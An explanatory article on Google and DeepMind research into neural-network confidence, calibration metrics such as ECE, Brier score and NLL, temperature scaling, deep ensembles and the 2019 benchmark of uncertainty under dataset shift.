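# Google research on predictive uncertainty and underspecification under distribution shift

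## Confidence, calibration and data that differ from the training data

In machine learning, predictive uncertainty is the part of a model's output that indicates how likely its answer is to be wrong. A program that sorts photographs or X-rays attaches a probability to each answer, and users decide whether to trust the answer based on that probability. From 2017 on, researchers at Google and its sister company DeepMind tested how reliable these probabilities are when the data change, as happens when a camera lens gets dirty or a hospital buys a new scanner. They found that the probabilities become less reliable on such data, and that the usual accuracy test does not show how a model will behave on it.

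Most of the work came from Google Research, which at the time included the deep-learning group Google Brain. The earliest work came from DeepMind, where Balaji Lakshminarayanan and two colleagues proposed deep ensembles in 2017. These average the predictions of several separately trained networks. At Cornell University, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that large networks had become overconfident. At Google Brain, Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) criticised the standard measure of that overconfidence in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), from Google Research and DeepMind, then published a benchmark, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, in which they tested the main methods on increasingly altered data. In November 2020, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, a group of forty mostly at Google,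 argued in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that a single training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on the usual test but behave differently elsewhere.

### What a classifier outputs, and what a test score promises

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. For each input, a neural network computes one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and rabbit become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network's answer is "cat", the most probable class, and its confidence is the probability of that answer, 0.67.

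Because the probabilities always add up to one and the network has no "none of them" class, it divides the full 100% among cat, dog and rabbit even when the picture shows a truck. The confidence can also be changed easily without changing the answer. Dividing all three scores by 2 before the softmax lowers the probability of "cat" from 0.67 to 0.51, but "cat" still ranks first. Guo and colleagues recommended this method, called temperature scaling, for correcting overconfident networks. The engineer picks the divisor that works best on examples the network did not train on.

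Engineers test a finished network on examples they held back from training. These come from the same source as the training examples, called the training distribution, and the share the network gets right is its held-out accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues describe the test as a contract that guarantees something about average performance on future data from that same distribution. The contract doesn't cover data from anywhere else.

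In the January 2020 Google blog post *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Snoek and Nado gave the example of neural networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The networks' accuracy varied widely at hospitals outside their training data, partly because of subtle differences in how each hospital takes and processes its images. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, measured an effect of this kind on 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems. They trained a network on images from two of them, Mount Sinai in New York and the National Institutes of Health. The network scored 0.931 on new images from those two systems and 0.815 on images from the third, in Indiana. The score is the chance that the network ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it.

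Part of the reason was that the network could use the hospital system an image came from to predict pneumonia. Pneumonia was reported for 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images, and a network could identify the hospital system from the image alone in more than 99.9% of the cases from those two sources. Sorting patients by hospital alone gave a score of 0.861. The held-back images had the same difference between hospitals, so using it also improved the network's score on the ordinary test. *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* notes that evaluators of chest X-ray software often overlook such failures because their test images tend to come from the same population as the training images.

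Dataset shift is any difference between the training distribution and the data a model receives in use. The 2019 benchmark dealt with two kinds. Under covariate shift, the input changes but the right answer is still one of the model's classes, as when a photograph of a dog is blurred. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input, in the strict sense, belongs to none of those classes. Snoek and Nado's example is an airplane shown to a classifier that has learned only cats and dogs. Ideally, the model's confidence would fall in step with its accuracy on the blurred dog, and it would give no class a high probability for the airplane. Success on these two kinds of shift would not guarantee success on others. For example, the hospitals in the X-ray study also differed in how common the disease was, which blurring a picture does not simulate.

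### Calibration

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, meaning that for every value p, the answers it gives with confidence p are right with probability p. For example, if a calibrated model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence each, about 90 of them should be right. Suppose the images it classifies then get darker, and it gets only 60 of 100 right while still being 90% confident in each answer. Its confidence now exceeds its accuracy by 30 percentage points. A model that got the same 60 right with 60% confidence would be just as inaccurate, but users could see from its lower confidence that its answers had become less reliable.

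Guo and colleagues at Cornell compared a five-layer network of a 1998 design with a modern 110-layer one, both trained to sort small photographs into 100 classes. The old network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The new one was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. They attribute this to training, which pushes up the probability of the right class on each example. Once a large network classifies nearly all the training examples correctly, the easiest way to improve its training score is to raise its confidence. In one run, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the quality of the probabilities got worse. Accuracy and calibration can therefore move in opposite directions even without any shift. Their remedy rests on the explicit assumption that the examples used to choose the divisor and those used to test it follow the same distribution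 as the training data. Without that assumption, the method provides no way to choose the divisor.

### Three ways to score probabilities

The benchmark and most later work report three metrics, and lower is better for each. Let N be the number of examples and K the number of classes.

Negative log-likelihood: NLL = −(1/N) Σₙ ln pₙ, where pₙ is the probability the model gave to the right class of example n.

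Brier score: BS = (1/N) Σₙ (1/K) Σₖ (pₙₖ − yₙₖ)², where pₙₖ is the probability for class k, and yₙₖ is 1 for the right class and 0 for every other. (Some papers leave out the division by K, which doubles the figures in a two-class problem.)

To calculate expected calibration error (ECE), one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, such as 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.7. Then ECE = Σᵢ (nᵢ/N) × |accᵢ − confᵢ|, where bin i holds nᵢ of the N answers, accᵢ is the share of answers in the bin that are right, and confᵢ is their average confidence.

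If the task in the 100 answers above is to tell cats from dogs, a right answer at 90% confidence adds −ln 0.9 = 0.105 to the NLL total and a wrong one adds −ln 0.1 = 2.303. For the Brier score, the amounts are 0.01 and 0.81. Before the shift, the average NLL is therefore 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325, and the Brier score is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. The other cases are calculated in the same way.

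| Case | NLL | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift: confidence 0.9, 90 right | 0.325 | 0.09 | 0 |
| After the shift: confidence 0.9, 60 right | 0.984 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| After the shift, with confidence lowered to 0.6: 60 right | 0.673 | 0.24 | 0 |

Lowering the confidence brings the ECE back to zero. The other two scores recover only partly, because they also penalize the 40 pictures the model now gets wrong.

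NLL and the Brier score are proper scoring rules. The idea comes from weather forecasting, where people wanted to pay or rank forecasters in a way that gave them no reason to misstate their beliefs. A rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe, and strictly proper if every other statement gives a worse one. The Brier score is strictly proper. If an event has probability q and the forecaster states p, the expected score with two outcomes is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when p = q. A rule that penalizes the absolute distance between forecast and outcome is not proper, because it rewards overconfidence. Someone who believes there is a 60% chance of rain expects a penalty of 0.48 for saying so, but only 0.40 for announcing 100%.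 Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in the standard reference, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat scores as rewards, so higher is better in their formulas. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, observe that most recent papers use the opposite convention.

Waghmare and Ziegel stress that different proper scoring rules can rank the same two imperfect models differently, even with unlimited data. NLL penalizes extreme mistakes heavily. One answer that gave the right class a probability of 0.0001 adds 9.2 to the total, as much as 87 correct answers at 90% confidence. The Brier score has the opposite weakness and barely penalizes errors about rare events. If a disease strikes one person in a thousand and a model predicts one in a hundred, the prediction is ten times too high, but the extra penalty is only (0.01 −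 0.001)², or about 0.00008.

### Reliability, resolution and the useless perfect forecast

A bad Brier score can have several causes, and a decomposition by the meteorologist Allan Murphy from 1973 separates them. In the notation of Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, for an event that either happens or does not:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

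Reliability is the average squared gap between the stated probability and how often the event then occurs. Despite the name, a low value is good, and zero means perfect calibration. Resolution is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the overall rate of the event, and it is high when the forecasts separate likely cases from unlikely ones. Uncertainty is r(1 − r), where r is the overall rate, and depends only on the data. In the shifted example, if the event is "the answer is right", reliability is (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09, resolution is 0 because every answer carries the same confidence, and uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. These add up to the 0.33 in the table.

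Siegert constructs an example in which overconfidence in one of six situations outweighs the benefit of exact forecasts in the other five. An event's probability is equally likely to be 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.35, 0.45 or 0.55. The forecaster states the exact probability in the first five situations but says 100% when it is 55%. Resolution is 0.029 and reliability is 0.034, so the total score is 0.2146, slightly worse than the 0.21 that anyone could get by always forecasting the average rate of 30%.

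A program that gave every patient at Mount Sinai a 34.2% chance of pneumonia, the rate in the hospital's own data, without using the X-ray would be perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. It would also be useless to a doctor because it could not distinguish patients who are ill from those who are not. Its resolution would be zero, and its Brier score would be just the uncertainty term, 0.342 × 0.658 = 0.225. For this reason, Gneiting and Raftery describe the goal of forecasting as the sharpest possible probabilities subject to calibration. The same program would be poorly calibrated at the NIH, where the rate was 1.2%, because its prediction for every patient would be 33 percentage points above that rate.

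Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proved that every strictly proper score, including NLL, has the same three-way split. This result doesn't cover ECE because, as Ovadia and colleagues point out, no proper scoring rule corresponds to it, and the empty forecast above reaches its best value. They included ECE because it is popular and intuitive.

### What is wrong with expected calibration error

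Nixon and colleagues catalogued other faults in ECE. The worst is that overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin can cancel out. In their example, 450 of 1,000 answers have a confidence of 0.52 and are all wrong, while the other 550 have a confidence of 0.58 and are all right. Both groups fall in the bin from 0.5 to 0.6, where the average confidence is 0.553 and the accuracy is 0.55, so the ECE is a nearly perfect 0.003. Yet the confidence should have been 0 for the wrong answers and 1 for the right ones. Splitting the bin at 0.55 raises the ECE of the same answers to 0.465.

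Equal-width bins are also a problem because networks tend to give most answers very high confidence, so one or two bins at the top hold nearly all the data and determine the result. Using more bins gives finer resolution but leaves fewer answers in each, which makes the estimates noisier. ECE also measures only the confidence in the class the model chose. It doesn't check whether a 15% probability for the second most likely disease is accurate, which may matter a good deal to a doctor.

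These choices change how effective a repair method appears and how it ranks against others. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, Nixon and colleagues applied a common repair called histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the share of correct answers in its bin. The usual ECE fell from 0.067 to 0.015, but when they computed the error separately for each class and averaged the results, it fell only from 0.224 to 0.181. In another test they ranked eight repair methods by 32 variants of the measure. Temperature scaling ranked first by ordinary ECE but third by the per-class variant, while a class-by-class version of histogram binning rose from sixth to first. They recommend bins that each hold the same number of answers, which made the rankings less dependent on the number of bins, though such bins can become very wide where answers are sparse.

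When results about shift show a gap like the 0.30 in the example, the gap is much too large to be an artefact of where the bins lie. Binning errors of the kind in the 1,000-answer example also mostly hide miscalibration rather than make it appear where there is none. But a difference of one or two hundredths between two methods on ordinary test data deserves little weight unless a proper score supports it. Ovadia and colleagues report two proper scores, the Brier score and NLL, alongside the ECE, so readers can check.

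None of these numbers can be calculated for the airplane, because neither "cat" nor "dog" is correct. The benchmark instead uses the model's confidence and the entropy of its probabilities, −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ, which measures how evenly they are spread. With two classes, entropy is highest, at 0.69, when each has a probability of 50%. A 99% probability of "cat" gives an entropy of 0.06, which is a bad sign for a picture of an airplane because the model should be uncertain.

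### Two sources of doubt, and the role of chance in training

A probability of 50% can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might give each answer 50% in both cases, but a dictionary would settle the meaning of the word, while nobody can look up the result of the next toss. Uncertainty from noise in the data, as with the coin, is called aleatoric, and uncertainty from not knowing the right model is called epistemic. The distinction depends on which features the data contain. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap when the data contain one feature but separate cleanly when a second is added, so uncertainty that came from noise in the first case can be removed in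 the second.

With several trained networks, one can try to tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart. Suppose two networks each assign a picture a 50% probability of being a cat and 50% of being a dog. Their average is 50–50, with an entropy of 0.69, and both predictions treat the picture as ambiguous. If instead one network gives 99% to cat and the other 99% to dog, the average and its entropy are the same, but each network's prediction has an entropy of only 0.06. The difference of about 0.63 comes from their disagreement and is usually counted as epistemic uncertainty, though not everybody accepts this. *Position* (2025), a critical review of the terminology, discusses such a pair of certain but contradictory models. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum here if it means disagreement, but close to its minimum if it means the number of models still under consideration, because only two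 are left.

Under dataset shift, epistemic uncertainty does not always shrink with more data, although textbooks describe it as the part that does. Young (2026) proves this with a small example in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. All the training data come from one place, where the labels are coin flips. At a second place, a hidden switch determines the label. A single example from the second place reveals the switch's setting, but no number of examples from the first gives any information about it. The standard formula still counts this uncertainty as epistemic. Similarly, another hundred thousand X-rays from New York may not teach a network anything about a scanner in Indiana. If a small share of the training data comes from the second place, more data does reduce the uncertainty, but the number of examples needed grows in proportion to one over that share. Young's result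 does not show that real shifts are usually this severe, but it does show that a larger sample from the training distribution will not necessarily resolve uncertainty about data from elsewhere.

The two networks in the cat-and-dog example could have had the same design and the same training data. A network starts from random weights and trains on the examples in a random order. A single number, the random seed, determines the pseudo-random numbers that software uses for both. Training again with the same seed produces the same network, apart from differences caused by hardware, while a new seed produces different weights but usually nearly the same held-out accuracy. The choice of seed is arbitrary, and deep ensembles average over several. D'Amour and colleagues used different seeds to test what determines a network's behaviour on shifted data. If two networks differ only in the seed and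 score alike on held-out data but behave differently on shifted data, then the held-out test did not determine their behaviour on the shifted data.

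## The 2019 Google benchmark of confidence under dataset shift

Guo and colleagues had shown how to correct an overconfident network when new data resemble its training data. Ovadia and colleagues tested how well that correction and competing methods work when the data change. As far as they knew, nobody had compared the main methods under dataset shift on a large scale, so they ran seven of them on six datasets and released the code and the models' predictions. They asked how trustworthy each method's probabilities are on shifted data, whether good calibration on ordinary test data carries over to shifted data, how accuracy and uncertainty change together as the shift grows, and whether any method does well consistently.

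Calibration got worse under stronger shift for every method, and good calibration on unshifted test data usually did not carry over to shifted data. Deep ensembles did best on most of the data. There are exceptions, some of which appear only in the paper's tables.

### Seven methods and six datasets

The baseline is a single network that uses its softmax output as its confidence. The second method applies temperature scaling to that network. Deep ensembles average the predictions of ten networks. Monte Carlo dropout averages repeated predictions from one network, switching off random parts of it each time. Variational inference learns a distribution for each weight instead of a single value. The last two methods apply dropout or variational inference only to the network's final layer, which saves most of the computation. An ensemble of ten needs ten times the computing and memory of one network,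 while dropout needs no extra memory but required 128 passes for every photograph.

Ovadia and colleagues left out methods that learn from examples of OOD data or add a "none of the above" class, because these make different assumptions and a fair comparison would be hard. They tuned each method's settings for the best NLL on held-out data, except on ImageNet.

| Data | Task | Shift | OOD inputs |
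|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, 10 classes | Rotated or displaced digits | Letters |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, 10 classes | 16 corruptions at 5 strengths | Photographs of house numbers |
| ImageNet | Photographs, 1,000 classes | The same 80 corruptions | None |
| 20 Newsgroups | Online posts on 10 topics | Posts on 10 other topics | Text from an unrelated collection |
| Criteo | Whether a user clicks an advertisement | Randomly replaced categories | None |
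| Bacterial genomes | DNA sequences, 10 classes | None | Sequences from 60 other classes |

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) designed the image corruptions for *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. Their standard set has 15 types, plus one extra for each of the four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital faults. Programs imitate the grain of a picture taken in poor light, the blur from a moving camera, fog, frost on the lens or heavy JPEG compression. These corruptions don't change an image's correct label, so accuracy and calibration can be calculated on every corrupted copy of the test set. Ovadia and colleagues also call the newsgroup posts from ten unfamiliar topics shifted data, but none of these posts belongs to a class the model knows, so strictly speaking they are OOD inputs.

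The genome task comes from *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019). Biologists keep discovering new bacteria, and the paper cites estimates that 60% to 80% of genomic sequences belong to bacteria not yet identified, so a classifier in real use would often receive sequences from unknown classes.

### How temperature scaling works, and how a shift defeats it

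Let z₁ to z_K be a network's raw scores for the K classes. Temperature scaling changes the softmax to

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the temperature T is one positive number for all inputs and all classes. T = 1 leaves the probabilities as they were. A larger T pulls them together, towards 1/K each, and a T below 1 pushes the highest one towards 100%.

After training, the engineer searches for the temperature T that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood (NLL) on held-out examples. The search takes a fraction of a second because T is a single number, and it doesn't change which class the network predicts.

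This correction works well on ordinary test data. Guo and colleagues reduced the ECE of their 110-layer network on 100 classes from 16.5% to 1.3%, and that of a 152-layer network on ImageNet from 5.5% to 1.9%. A more flexible correction, which multiplies the scores by a matrix of fitted numbers, raised the ECE on the 100-class task to 25.5%, because it had so many numbers to fit that it overfitted the held-out examples.

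An invented example shows what a shift does. A network tells cats from dogs, and on held-out pictures the class it chooses always scores 4 higher than the other. Its confidence is 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or 98%, but only 88% of its answers are right. The NLL is lowest when confidence equals accuracy. Setting T = 2 achieves this by halving the gap to 2, which lowers confidence to 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%. Then a dirty camera lens blurs the pictures. The gap between the raw scores shrinks from 4 to 3, but accuracy drops to 65%.

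| Pictures | Accuracy | Confidence at T = 1 | at T = 2 | at T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, held-out | 88% | 98% | 88% | 69% |
| Blurred | 65% | 95% | 82% | 65% |

The blur lowered the network's confidence, but not nearly enough. T = 2 still helps, cutting the excess confidence on blurred pictures from 30 percentage points to 17. Removing the rest would require T = 5, a value the engineer couldn't find from the clear pictures. T = 5 also wouldn't work for all pictures, because it would make the network 19 points underconfident on clear ones.

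At Berkeley, Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022) found the same conflict in real networks in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*. They pooled the ordinary ImageNet test pictures with 75 corrupted versions and fitted one temperature to the whole pool. The network was then well calibrated on the pool as a whole but not on its parts, such as the pictures with the strongest Gaussian noise. Fitting a separate temperature to each version did calibrate each one. They then trained a simple regression to predict a temperature from each picture's features. On corrupted versions that neither method had used for fitting, a 50-layer network had an average ECE of 6.9% without scaling, 5.7% with one shared temperature and 4.6% with the predicted ones. To use this method, an engineer needs labelled examples of several shifts beforehand, and they have to resemble the shift that later occurs.

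### Results on corrupted photographs

Ovadia and colleagues trained a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet, then tested each on all 80 combinations of corruption and strength. The table gives the median and 75th-percentile ECE across those 80 test sets, so a quarter of the test sets had an ECE above the 75th-percentile figure.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, 75th percentile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, 75th percentile |
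|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Deep ensembles | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |

At the median on CIFAR-10, temperature scaling removes more than half of the plain network's calibration error (ECE) and comes close to ensembles and dropout. At the 75th percentile, the rescaled network's confidence is off by 18 percentage points and the ensembles' by 11. The difference is larger on ImageNet, where ensembles are off by about 5 points and the rescaled network by 13. Rescaling also helps less there as the shift grows, much as in the cat-and-dog example. It removes nearly half of the plain network's ECE at the 25th percentile of corruptions but only about a fifth at the 75th.

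Ensembles were better calibrated than temperature scaling and dropout under strong corruption, but the three methods were about equal under mild corruption. At the 25th percentile on CIFAR-10, ensembles had an ECE of 0.031, slightly worse than temperature scaling's 0.022 and dropout's 0.021. Ensembles were also the most accurate method under shift, and doubling the width of a single network did not reproduce their advantage.

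The proper scores support this, but the published tables contain two slips. In one, the paper's formula for the Brier score divides by the number of classes, but its tables report plain sums. With ten classes, the worst possible score after division is 0.2, for full confidence in a wrong class, yet the CIFAR-10 table contains a 0.747. On the summed scale, which runs from 0 to 2, the median CIFAR-10 scores were 0.299 for ensembles, 0.349 for dropout, 0.392 for temperature scaling and 0.425 for the plain network. Ensembles also had the lowest Brier score at the other two quartiles on both datasets.

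The second slip is in the NLL figures for CIFAR-10, where the 25th and 75th percentile labels are swapped. The table lists the plain network's 25th percentile as 2.356 and its 75th as 0.578, but a 25th percentile can't be higher than a 75th. With the labels corrected, the 75th percentile is 2.356 for the plain network, about 1.68 for both temperature scaling and dropout, and 1.543 for ensembles.

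At the median on ImageNet, dropout's ECE is less than half the plain network's, but its Brier score is worse, at 0.754 against 0.733, and temperature scaling beats both with 0.726. By Murphy's decomposition, good calibration with a poor Brier score suggests low resolution. The lack of tuning on ImageNet may have contributed. The paper's statement that dropout "consistently performed better" than temperature scaling holds on ImageNet for ECE but not for the Brier score or the NLL. The paper also describes last-layer dropout as worse than the plain network on shifted images, although on ImageNet it was slightly better by every score in the table.

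Ovadia and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 networks on out-of-distribution inputs, using photographs of house numbers. Temperature scaling did well on these, producing probabilities with the highest entropy of all the methods. Ensembles also had high entropy, and their high-confidence predictions on corrupted pictures were more accurate.

### Digits, newsgroups, advertisements and genomes

On rotated and displaced MNIST digits, all the methods lost accuracy at about the same rate, but their Brier scores diverged widely. Variational inference had the lowest accuracy on the unshifted test set but by far the best Brier score under heavy shift, because it was less confident overall and less often wrong when it was confident. Most of the other methods were highly confident when given images of letters instead of digits.

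The method did not keep this lead on larger problems. It still did well on CIFAR-10, where its Brier score at the 75th percentile was 0.604, second only to the ensembles' 0.572, though the researchers had to alter the network to make it work. They found it difficult to get working on ImageNet and on the text network, and it failed outright on the Criteo data. Its Brier score there was 0.512 at all three quartiles, about what a network would get by predicting with near certainty that no ad would be clicked. Anyone who tested the seven methods only on MNIST would have picked the wrong one, and Ovadia and colleagues warn that the ranking on MNIST does not reflect the ranking elsewhere.

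The newsgroup classifier, a small network that reads a post word by word, got 95.5% of ordinary test posts right. In practice, a system like this would use an uncertainty threshold to decide which posts to pass to a person, which only works if its answers are more uncertain on unfamiliar posts. Ensembles were the only method with consistently higher entropy on the ten unfamiliar topics. Temperature scaling barely raised entropy. Both last-layer methods did worse than the plain network and gave more wrong answers at high confidence, especially on the unrelated text.

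The Criteo data consist of 37 million records of online advertisements, each with 13 numbers and 26 categories. To imitate categories coming and going over time, Ovadia and colleagues randomly replaced categories, raising the probability of replacement to increase the shift. Only about a quarter of the records are clicks, so they measured ranking instead of accuracy, using the same kind of score as in the X-ray study. Ensembles ranked the records best at most levels of shift. They also had the best Brier score up to a replacement probability of about 60%, above which dropout did better. Dropout had the best median ECE, at 0.085, compared with 0.097 for the plain network and 0.100 for ensembles.

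Temperature scaling made the predicted probabilities worse on these data, raising the median Brier score from 0.385 to 0.391, the median NLL from 0.788 to 0.829 and the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113. A fitted temperature below 1 would explain this. If a network is slightly underconfident on held-out data, such a temperature sharpens its probabilities, which adds to the error if the network becomes overconfident on scrambled data.

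In the Google blog post, Snoek and Nado wrote that temperature scaling "often made things worse on shifted data". The tables show this only for Criteo. On corrupted photographs, temperature scaling improved on the plain network at every quartile and by every score. More generally, the benchmark shows that temperature scaling does too little under strong shift. This is a weaker criticism, but still a serious one for anyone who relies on the corrected probabilities.

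The absolute Criteo scores are more concerning than the ranking. Predicting a 25% chance of a click for every advertisement would give a Brier score of about 0.38 on the summed scale. The plain network's median score is no better, and at the 75th percentile even the best methods, dropout (0.393) and ensembles (0.395), do worse than this constant prediction.

The genome results are similar. The classifiers got about 80% of sequences from the ten known classes right. In a test that mixed these with sequences from 60 unknown classes, ensembles did best, followed by dropout and then temperature scaling. But even with ensembles, fewer than 65% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were right. The exact figure depends on how many unknown bacteria the test contains, because every answer about them counts as wrong. Still, a shortfall of at least 25 points is large, and this task is probably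 the closest of the six to a problem that users would actually face.

### Artificial corruptions, real shifts and fair comparisons

Hendrycks and Dietterich's programs alter only the pictures, without changing the people, places and machines behind them or the share of each class. Ovadia and colleagues acknowledge that scrambling advertising categories is also a crude imitation of real shift. The quartiles give all 80 corruptions equal weight, though a given camera may be used in fog every week and never behind frosted glass. They describe a range of difficulty but don't predict the error to expect in use.

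In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues at Imperial College London tested how well the 2019 findings hold under real shifts. They trained 420 models on eight tasks, with shifts such as a new mammography scanner, a different way of staining tissue, or wildlife cameras in new places. They caution that observations on synthetic corruptions may not hold for realistic shifts, and some didn't: recent methods built to improve calibration under shift were not reliably better than simpler ones. The finding on ensembles did hold, as averaging just three models improved calibration on shifted data whichever correction they combined it with.

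Another limitation is that the benchmark applied temperature scaling only to the plain network. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues, 2020) argues that methods should be compared by NLL only after each is given its own best temperature, because otherwise the ranking can be almost arbitrary. When the paper did this on ordinary test data, plain networks matched dropout and variational inference in most cases, so a small lead for dropout over an unscaled network means little. Ensembles keep their lead despite this objection, because they also clearly beat the benchmark's rescaled plain network under strong shift. Rescaling the ensembles might even have increased their lead. In *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022), a temperature chosen on ordinary ImageNet images improved ensembles of more than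 three networks on corrupted images. Rescaling a single network the same way made it worse on the corrupted images, contrary to the 2019 tables, so whether rescaling helps a single network depends on the network and the temperature its held-out data happen to give.

Ovadia and colleagues used small networks trained from scratch. In the Imperial College tests, models that started from large pretrained ones were better calibrated under shift. But temperature scaling is also weak on newer networks. Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues (2026) tested it on a vision transformer, a newer and larger type of network, in *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration*. They fitted the temperature on clean pictures in 100 classes. Scaling reduced the ECE from 15.7% to 13.9% at the mildest corruption and from 33.0% to 29.3% at the strongest.

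They also tested a rule with two fitted numbers instead of one. It gives each picture its own temperature, which is higher when the network's confidence ranks low among the held-out examples. This rule was also fitted only on clean pictures, and it reduced the ECE at the strongest corruption to 9.9%. It relies on a corruption leaving the ranking of confidences roughly intact while distorting their size. The comparison may overstate the rule's advantage, because ordinary temperature scaling hardly worked for this network even on clean pictures, where it left an ECE of 9.4%.

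Roschewitz and colleagues found a fix for single models that takes less computation. To the held-out examples used for fitting the temperature, they added about a tenth as many pictures of textures unrelated to the task. This improved calibration on shifted data across all eight tasks, even for medical images that look nothing like the textures. On several tasks it also worsened calibration on ordinary test data, as one would expect if the textures raise the temperature. Going from T = 2 to T = 5 had the same effect on the clear pictures of cats and dogs. With ensembles, the textures often worsened calibration on shifted data too, and rescaling each network on ordinary held-out examples before averaging worked better.

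## Ensembles of separately trained networks

Deep ensembles gave the most reliable probabilities in most of the 2019 tests, although no part of the method is designed for shifted data. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell; preprint December 2016, conference paper 2017) proposed the method as an alternative to Bayesian neural networks, which use a probability distribution over their weights and are harder to train.

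### The algorithm and its cost

For a classifier, the procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a training loss that is a proper scoring rule. The usual one, NLL, qualifies.
2. Give M networks of the same design different random starting weights. The recommended M is 5.
3. Train each network on the whole training set, in its own random order and independently of the others.
4. For a new input x, average the networks' probabilities for each class y:

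p(y | x) = (1/M) Σₘ pₘ(y | x)

If three networks give "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the ensemble averages them to 0.7. To predict a number, each of the M networks outputs a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ². The ensemble's mean μ is the average of the networks' means, and its variance is (1/M) Σₘ σₘ² + (1/M) Σₘ (μₘ − μ)². The second term grows as the networks' means differ more.

The original version included optional adversarial training, which adds a copy of each training example, altered by 1% of the input range in the direction that raises the loss. This helped on handwritten digits, but on photographs of house numbers the benefit faded as the number of networks grew. Later work usually leaves it out.

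Older ensemble methods often trained each member on a different random sample of the data, drawn with replacement. Such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, because the chance of never drawing a given example in N draws is (1 − 1/N)ᴺ, or about 37%. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this sampling made their ensembles worse. Random starting weights and a random data order made the networks different enough, and each network could learn from all the data.

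Computation and memory use grow in proportion to the number of networks, M, but the networks can train in parallel, so training need not take longer. Most of the benefit comes from the first few networks. On ImageNet, the test error was 22.2% with one network, 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten. The NLL was 0.959, 0.809 and 0.789 respectively, so five networks gave nearly 90% of the NLL improvement that ten did. Five is still a common choice, according to the review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026).

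Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on images of digits and tested them on images of letters. As the researchers added networks to the ensemble, the entropy of its predictions rose much faster than that of Monte Carlo dropout, which remained almost certain about some letters. The ensemble's members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. Every member can therefore make a confident prediction on an unfamiliar input that resembles a familiar one.

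### Separating noise from disagreement

The entropy comparison between two cat-and-dog networks extends to any number of members. Suppose five networks all give "cat" a probability of 0.5, or instead give it 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.5. The average is 0.5 both times, and its entropy splits into two parts:

H(average prediction) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + disagreement

A 50–50 prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, and a prediction of 0.99 or 0.01 has an entropy of 0.08 bits. The members' mean entropy in the second case is therefore (4 × 0.08 + 1)/5, or about 0.26 bits.

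| Members' probabilities of "cat" | Entropy of the average | Mean entropy of the members | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01, 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.26 bits | 0.74 bits |

The mean entropy again represents aleatoric uncertainty, which a sharper photograph might reduce, and the disagreement represents epistemic uncertainty, for which more labelled pictures of this kind might help.

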